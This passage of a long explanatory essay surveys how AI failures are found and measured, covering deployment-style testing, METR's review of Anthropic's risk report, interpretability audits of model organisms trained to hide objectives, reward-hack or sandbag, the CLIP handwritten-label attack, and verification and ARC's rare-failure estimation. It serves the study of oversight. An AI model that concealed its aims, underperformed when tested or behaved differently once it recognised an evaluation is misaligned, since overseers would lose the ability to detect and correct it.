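The new model receives messages like those it will receive after release, which contain fewer signs of a test. In Srivastava's terms, the method brings ε close to δ. A trigger that appears in a tenth of real conversations would then appear in about a tenth of the tests, and 29 tests would have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The developer doesn't need to know what the trigger is, as long as somebody recognises the failure in the reply.

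OpenAI compared the forecasts with what happened after it released models in its GPT-5 series. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the forecasts were right 92% of the time about whether a problem would become more or less common. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so half of the errors were larger than that. If the forecast is 3 failures in 10,000 messages, an error of 1.5 times means the true rate is 2 or 4.5 in 10,000.

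OpenAI's method was much more accurate than Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But OpenAI's task was easier, because its method counts failures that have already appeared in a large sample, while Jones and colleagues extrapolated to failures that had not yet appeared.

The sample size limits how rare a failure the method can measure. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations and could measure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages. With one new reply per conversation, a failure that rare would appear six or seven times in the sample. If users send a billion messages a day, the same failure would happen about 5,000 times a day.

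Testing a new model on conversations people had with an older one can't cover the new uses that a more capable model attracts. Because the older model wrote its side of each conversation, the test may miss a failure that develops over several of the new model's own replies. It would also miss a planted backdoor if nobody had used its secret trigger yet. Outside testers can't repeat the test unless the developer shares its users' conversations.

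### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to decide whether to release a model despite these gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the case for its own models. It distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent misalignment, where misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in most situations, so ordinary tests have a good chance of finding it, whereas context-dependent misalignment appears only when certain conditions trigger it.

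Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It is more cautious about context-dependent misalignment, arguing that the expected harm is low and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

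Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

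Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas Besch and colleagues could drive the cars themselves. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

Unlike a clean test record, a sound argument that a model lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe also covers triggers that no tester thought of. But the argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and Anthropic warns that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Developers also measure capabilities largely by testing behaviour, and a model that recognised such a test could perform below its ability. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities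 than it believes.

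## Does looking inside a network reveal failures that testing misses?

Someone who can read a network's internals might find a failure that depends on a hidden trigger without activating that trigger, just as an engineer with Volkswagen's source code could have found the test-detection software without driving a car. Researchers disagree about how much mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, can add to testing.

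### Four views of what internals can add

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs matter and can't study the parts of a system separately, for example to learn whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to search for harmful inputs more efficiently, and can retrain the model to check for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Only part of this argument depends on interpretability, since an auditor can use gradients to attack a model without understanding how it works.

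*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because black-box tests show how the system actually behaves. This is true for the inputs tested, provided the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares testing a model for deception to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable. He wants a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, although Amodei's own bet was on five to ten years. He also hopes interpretability will give the company a commercial advantage.

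Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who still believe this see the flaws of testing clearly but overlook equally serious flaws in their own tools. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable against an AI far smarter than people, but he still wants both because their errors may differ. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal tool misses 50%. Using both would miss 10% if the misses were independent, but still 20% if the tool missed every model that the tests missed.

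Hendrycks and Hiscott take the most sceptical position in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, which scientists usually study through large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without tracing every molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

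Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite mechanistic interpretability's poor track record. One method of highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network's output produced nearly the same pictures after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In another case, researchers spent months finding the units behind one skill of a large language model, but a slight change in the task's format weakened the result. Hendrycks and Hiscott still don't recommend relying on behaviour alone. They favour studying patterns of activity across many units, which also requires access to the internals. Their weather example supports studying mechanisms at a coarser level, since forecasters still use the physics of heat and pressure.

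### What the tools read out

The tools in these debates extract different things from a network:

- Attribution estimates how much each part of an input affected the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in that part. If a loan model's score were 3 × income + 0 × age, the attribution would be 3 for income and 0 for age. In a real network, the numbers hold only near the input tested.
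- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of patterns called features, drawn from a very long list, with only a few active at a time. Researchers, or another AI model, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature that Amodei describes stands for "genres of music that express discontent".
- Circuit tracing follows the influence of one feature on another. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin.
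- An activation probe is a small classifier that detects one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is false. It often just computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probes were "really simple, really boring" but worked.

Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they have to name the property they are looking for first. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour also require someone to name the behaviour in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features, so it could reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, but researchers would have to notice it in a very long list. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

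### How researchers predicted CLIP's errors

An early success came from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. CLIP can label pictures by matching them with written descriptions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied its individual units, or neurons, by collecting the pictures that activated each one most strongly and generating artificial pictures to activate it further. One neuron responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and the text "$$$".

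If a word and the object it names activate the same neuron, writing on an object might change the label CLIP gives it. According to the contribution notes in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, one of CLIP's developers proposed this attack after the discovery that CLIP used text to classify images, and a colleague confirmed that it worked. In one of the paper's examples, activating the finance neuron made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. An attacker needed only pen and paper, because handwritten labels often caused misclassifications too.

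The researchers had correctly predicted a new kind of failure in a network that nobody had tampered with. However, according to the same notes, the developer had already observed CLIP learning to read, though the notes don't explain how the developer observed this. A black-box tester with the same suspicion could have found the errors by photographing objects with handwritten labels. Examining the neurons also didn't show how often CLIP would misread an ordinary photograph.

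Studying the neurons also didn't reveal everything CLIP had learned. It could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP stored this information in a more complicated form, so they could have missed a failure that depended on it.

Knowing the mechanism also gave researchers a place to attempt a repair. *Dyslexify* (2025) uses probes to find the layers where information about written text enters CLIP's overall summary of an image. It then switches off the responsible attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that this search gets noisier in deeper networks and proposes another that needs no labelled examples. KataGo's developers, by contrast, don't know where in the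 network to attempt a repair.

### A hidden objective and four teams

A failure like CLIP's is a poor basis for comparing tools, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in the laboratory.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or its training data.

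The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success isn't clear evidence for interpretability. Casper and colleagues call the first kind of access white-box and the second outside-the-box, which also covers documentation and other information about how developers built a model. A team with the training data can search it for documents about the objective without knowing anything about the network's internals. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools, but that doesn't show how they would have done without them. To separate the two advantages, researchers would need several teams with only the weights and several with only the data, because a single team might fail through bad luck.

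*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which investigators searched for models that deliberately performed below their ability. Sparse autoencoders and probes showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming. They acknowledge that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have worked during the game.

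### Pando: could the investigator have just asked?

A tool can help investigators and still reveal nothing they couldn't have learned by asking the model better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. Suppose investigators find a hidden rule 60% of the time by chatting with a model and 80% of the time with a view of its internals. If they could also have reached 80% by asking the model to explain its decisions, the 20-point difference exaggerates what the internals add.

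Zhong and colleagues state the limit mathematically. If two ideal predictors see the same examples and the same explanation from the model, and only one also sees the tool's output, then

0 ≤ accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decisions. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can help. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats, which is less than a hundredth of a bit. A tool can therefore produce a gain of that size while adding very little information.

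To control for the confounder, the researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether anyone keeps logs. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts. Some models also learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some learned no explanation.

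An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, inferred a rule and predicted the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The agent's average accuracy depended on what else it received:

| Extra information | No explanation taught | True explanation taught | False explanation taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
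| Relevance patching, a refined form of attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. When they gave false explanations or none, attribution added roughly three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. In these conditions, attribution's advantage was larger with less data, and relevance patching added about ten points with only three example decisions.

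Attribution scores depended heavily on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule, while the scores from most other tools depended mainly on which fact it was, or on nothing that helped. A model deciding whether to buy a car has to represent the car's colour to read the input, even if colour has no effect on the decision. Detecting the colour inside the model therefore doesn't show that it affects the decision.

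A simple program that used no internals did almost as well as attribution, which used the gradients. The program was designed for rules known to be decision trees. It took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten examples, and scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. Auditors of real models don't have this knowledge, since a real model's behaviour need not follow a decision tree. On the hardest rules, which used four facts, every method scored about 57% to 61%, not far above guessing.

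Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is plausible for current circuit tracing and autoencoders, but the setting may not suit them. The researchers used ready-made autoencoders for a standard model, which may have no feature for a rule added by later training. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 variations of the method. The agent improved on relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of information.

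### AuditBench: the best black-box tools did better

Pando's investigators had to predict individual decisions, and so where a behaviour occurs, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover what the behaviour was. They gave each copy of a language model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or cheating on impossible programming problems. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods. This gave 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, training source and method.

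The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write the openings of many texts, which the target then continued without the usual chat format.

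The tool's success depended on the variety of the openings. When the investigator had to write its own openings, it didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs, and its results were no better than with chat alone. The tool counts as black-box, but using it requires more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives.

White-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. On these models, five white-box tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, which also penalised confessions, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools on average. Even in the best case, they did worse than the best black-box tools.

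Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which a sparse autoencoder clearly helped. The model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of governments. However, the investigator found it in 15 runs with text completion and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

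Sometimes a tool provided the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool changed the activations to make models more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. Investigators followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. A better investigator might succeed more often with the same tools.

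### Biased medical advice

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) tested whether the value of a model's internals to an auditor depends on the behaviour being audited. The researchers planted one of three biases in models that answered medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Another language model then audited 163 models in which a bias had taken hold. In each audit, it saw ten biased answers and then questioned the model, with or without readings from that model's internals.

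The auditor was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. All three white-box tools helped with race, but the one that altered a model's activations made the auditor worse at finding the age bias, by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Access to internals therefore did not always help where questioning worked least well.

Questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. How often a model did this correlated at 0.79 with how well a black-box auditor identified its bias. The researchers had trained the models only to choose answers, not to reason, so the models hadn't been taught to reveal the bias. An auditor can't count on a model to mention its bias if it has learned to conceal its reasons.

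### Are planted failures like real ones?

Except for CLIP, all of these results come from behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's success on such behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally. This objection also applies to the black-box results. Text completion did especially well on models that had learned from documents, probably because it led them to write similar documents. A failure that developed gradually in ordinary training might leave no such text to recover.

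In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easy it is to find in the model's internals. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the models' internals still differed greatly in how easy they were to read. Quirks mixed into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise, were often among the hardest to find.

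The researchers then trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones. An activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones. The tools generally worked best when investigators could compare a model with a version from before it had the quirk. Auditors of a leading commercial model often have no suitable earlier version.

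These findings suggest that standard experiments make interpretability look better than it is, but experiments can also understate it. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined models from *Pando* and *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that planting a behaviour had often damaged the model's general abilities. In both sets, a white-box tool that translates intermediate activations into words tended to work better on models that had kept or regained more of those abilities. The tool's failure on a damaged model is therefore weaker evidence that it would fail on a healthy one. These results are correlations, and in the medical models the relationship reversed for one bias.

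Real audits are also harder because an auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether it has a hidden fault. All 56 models in AuditBench had something to find, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. In a real audit, if nine out of ten warnings were false, the developer would have to investigate all of them or learn to ignore them.

### What weak tools say about mechanism

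Poor results from current tools don't show that knowledge of a network's mechanism is useless. Ewing and Humfrey saw fatigue cracks under a microscope 58 years before the work that led to a law of crack growth. In 1910, someone judging the microscope by whether it improved forecasts of axle life might have given up on it. A probe that reliably detected a hidden trigger, as in Srivastava's calculation, would also be valuable.

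More labour might also help. One person spending a minute on each of 30 million features would need 57 years without a break. Nanda accepts that large numbers of AIs working as researchers could examine every feature in detail, but he won't predict what they might discover. Meanwhile, the human researchers in his team have become less ambitious. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes their move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks where they can check whether a method works. It cites work at Anthropic in which simply adjusting a model's activations did more than complex methods to deal with the model's awareness of being tested.

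But the prospect of better tools doesn't justify trusting the current ones. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) still considered it unclear whether current mechanistic methods were adequate for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle poorly. The most convincing evidence would be more cases like CLIP, in which researchers identify a naturally occurring failure from a network's internals before anyone has seen it, and before a black-box tester with the same time and budget finds it.

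Even then, they would have predicted only the kind of failure. Attribution shows which parts of an input mattered, and an autoencoder shows which concepts were active, but neither gives the probability of failure. Someone would still have to measure that in tests or calculate it from the weights.

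## Can failure rates be calculated from a network's weights?

An engineer doesn't need to release a lift car to calculate how fast it will rise without a brake. A neural network's weights determine its output just as strictly, so anyone who has them could in principle calculate how it will behave. Doing this for all inputs at once is difficult, because even the small digit-reading network has about 10^1888 possible input images. Researchers have two main ways to address this. Formal verification proves that no input in a stated region causes a stated failure. Mechanistic estimation deduces the probability of a failure from the weights instead of counting failures in sampled runs.

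### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Both neurons use ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. Suppose that any output above 1.5 counts as a failure. A tester could try a million values of x and still leave gaps between them, but bound propagation covers the whole range:

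1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound rules out an output of 2.5 but not one of 1.6. It is loose because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. One way to tighten it is to split the range of x. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the failure can't happen.

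Splitting gets expensive, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. A cheaper remedy is to bound each neuron with a sloping line instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the two lines are added, x cancels:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

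This gives the exact maximum without any splitting. In larger networks the lines leave some slack, so the best tools combine them with splitting.

A proof of this kind covers inputs that random tests almost never reach. An adversarial example can be so rare that billions of random changes to an image would miss it, but the proof fails if one exists anywhere inside the region.

### From collision avoidance to image networks

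Some of the first networks that researchers verified came from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores the possible turns. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues demonstrated Reluplex, a verification program, on these networks. One property they checked was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

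The networks have about 13,000 weights each and are still a standard benchmark. They appear in an annual contest that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task consists of a network, a time limit and a property. The property has a precondition, which states the region of inputs, and a postcondition, which states what the outputs must satisfy there. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 tasks included the following:

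| Network | Weights | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in an expected range for given ranges of sensor readings |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Not specified here |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

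Entering a network in the contest doesn't mean the tools can verify it. VGGNet-16 was in the extended track because fewer than half of the participants voted to include it in the regular one. The designers of the vision transformer tasks used few layers to make verification easier, and the resulting networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The sentence classifier, the only network in the contest that handles language, is tiny compared with a chat model, which has billions of weights.

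SobolBox, the lowest-ranked of the seven tools, treats the network as a black box. It tries well-spread inputs and searches near the worst ones. It can find real failures, but if it finds none, it reports that the property holds without having proved it. SobolBox was entered in only nine of the 25 benchmarks, so its low rank is weak evidence against black-box search.

### Why a proof needs a written property

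A proof shows that the failure rate is zero inside its region but gives no information about inputs outside it. Engineers can use this to bound the overall rate if they know the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. If 99.9% of inputs in use fall inside the region, the failure that the proof rules out can occur on at most 0.1% of inputs.

However, somebody has to write both the region and the failure as formulas. This is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. It is harder for images, because nobody has a formula for all the pictures that contain a cat. People usually check instead that small changes to the pixels don't change the label, but a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog can pass this check by also labeling every slightly changed version of the picture a dog.

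One benchmark in the contest works around this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its designers attached a second network that generates runway pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. They could then state the property in terms of positions and headings, but the proof covers only pictures the second network can generate.

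A verifier can't check for a kind of failure that nobody has listed, because it has no postcondition for it. The lift engineers of the 1920s could have proved that the clamps stop every falling car, but the proof would not have covered a car that rises. With a language model, even listed kinds of failure are hard to check for, because nobody can write a formula that separates harmful from harmless advice in every conversation.

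### Three conditions, each one in a million

A verifier is also of limited use when a failure is possible but extremely rare, because a single counterexample rules out a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate the probability of failure instead. It describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the idea with an imaginary detector that outputs 1 if a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Suppose that researchers examine the detector and learn that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. They also learn from the model's structure that the conditions are independent. If each holds once in a million inputs, the probability of a catastrophe is

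10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case, which would take 32 years at a billion runs a second. Estimating the probability of each of the three conditions separately takes about a million runs per condition, or 3 million in total. Both run counts are rough, and an estimate to within 10% would take about 100 times as many runs by either method.

The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent, and independence was also the weak point of Butler and Finelli's redundant programs. If one input in a billion triggers all three conditions together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input. Researchers therefore have to derive independence from the network's structure, because they can't tell from the samples whether it holds.

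### The matching sampling principle

Real networks will rarely have such a simple structure. ARC nevertheless conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. In words, every type of network has an estimator that uses a short explanation of a particular network's structure to calculate its average output, at least as accurately as sampling would in about the same computing time. In symbols, the estimator G must satisfy

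E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

- M_θ(c, x) is the output of the network with weights θ. The input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and E and Var are the average and the variance over the part in the subscript.
- π is the explanation. Its length may be at most a fixed multiple of the length of the weights.
- ε sets the precision. The estimator may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs, so an ε of 0.01 allows the time of 10,000 runs.

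The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have after 1/ε² runs. The context c stops the explanation from simply containing the answer, because a short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context.

ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator must never rely on unchecked behaviour resembling checked behaviour. Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input, a first look at its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all of 100 inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator keeps the initial estimate of 0 for all the untried inputs, so it gives 100/2^30, or about 0.0000001. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator must be given that explanation to produce the right answer.

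This strictness is meant for models that behave well whenever anyone checks, though it looks wasteful. In a mechanistic estimate, a hundred good answers don't count as evidence that the next one will be good.

ARC wants a complete explanation that a program can calculate with, even if it is as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable. Most interpretability researchers look for a partial account that a person can understand.

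ARC defends the principle by arguing that any pattern strong enough for sampling to detect must have a cause, which the explanation can point to. Suppose a naive calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits will output 1 50% of the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

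The principle is unproven, and it would be of little use if nobody could find the explanations. Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden backdoors give reason to doubt that explanations can always be found from finished weights. One of ARC's researchers accepts that deliberately obfuscated weights could make such analysis hopeless. To avoid this problem, ARC proposes building the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes this would take at most about as much computation as the training itself.

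### Rare words in small language models

ARC's first experiments on rare outputs still relied on samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often random text would make a small language model predict a particular word or word fragment next. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on more than four billion inputs of each kind. They then chose target words and fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

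Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so few that plain sampling would almost always miss the target. Two methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that made the target more likely. Two others extrapolated, one from the model's internal activations and the other from its final scores. The method based on activations split the final activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. It then paired every first part with every second part, which turned the 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and took as its estimate the share of artificial runs that would produce the target.

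Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the behaviour. If the search can't find a trigger, importance sampling will probably estimate the failure rate as zero.

### Calculating through a wide random network

In May 2026 ARC published a method for calculating a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, the same basic type of network as the digit reader. The weights were random, as they are before training starts, and the inputs followed a normal distribution.

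Cumulant propagation carries a summary of the distribution of inputs through the network, layer by layer. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

The two-neuron network from earlier shows why each order matters. Suppose x now follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

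- Averages: ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each average 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so the output averages about 0.80. This is exact and takes no runs.
- Covariance: each neuron has a variance of about 0.34, which would give the output a variance of 0.68 if the neurons were independent. But they are never both positive, and their covariance of −0.16 reduces the true variance to about 0.36. An error here would carry over into the next layer.
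- Higher orders: a normal distribution with this average and variance exceeds 3 about 0.013% of the time. The real output does so 0.27% of the time, about 20 times as often. Second-order cumulants alone can therefore badly underestimate a rare event.

In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to normally distributed. The higher-order corrections are then small, and the method needs only the first few. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

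At a width of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. In some four-layer cases, they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

To test rare events, the researchers changed the end of a network so that it output 1 when a value exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. The method's relative error was typically under 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about one in 570,000. It beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

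These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise them for the hardware.

### Deeper networks

Small errors in the summary build up from layer to layer, and ARC ran a public contest in 2026 partly to find better ways to handle this. The contest allowed any method, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

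The first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, a notice from the contest's host, reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the second-phase networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October.

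*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that third-order cumulant propagation improved on an unnamed baseline by a factor of 46 with four layers but only 1.3 with 32, where the method was also unstable. At 32 layers, a simpler version that stopped at second-order cumulants had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The most accurate entries published no explanation of their methods, so the survey can't show whether any of them found a way to calculate through deep networks. Some entrants used a calculation to correct a sampled estimate, and one reported a gain of about 2.4 times.

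The contest shows that sampling is hard to beat even on deep networks with no learned structure. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is about the best possible estimator, not the ones people have found so far.

### Trained networks

A network with random weights has no useful behaviour, so calculating its failure rate matters only as a step towards calculating a trained network's. Training creates structure, and ARC expects that this structure can make particular higher-order cumulants, which the current method leaves out, much more important. The explanation would have to identify which ones to track.

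In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final set of weights, but it had not fully solved even this case. ARC also published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks each with fewer than 1,500 weights, as a challenge to other researchers. According to the news site 4o4-ai, the largest of these that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The digit-reading network has about 800 times as many.

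Paul Christiano, a co-author of the May paper, returned to lead ARC in 2026. As of 12 November, ARC's blog listed no method that works for trained networks in general. The ARC researcher who wrote about obfuscation says the centre doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of using learned structure to improve an estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

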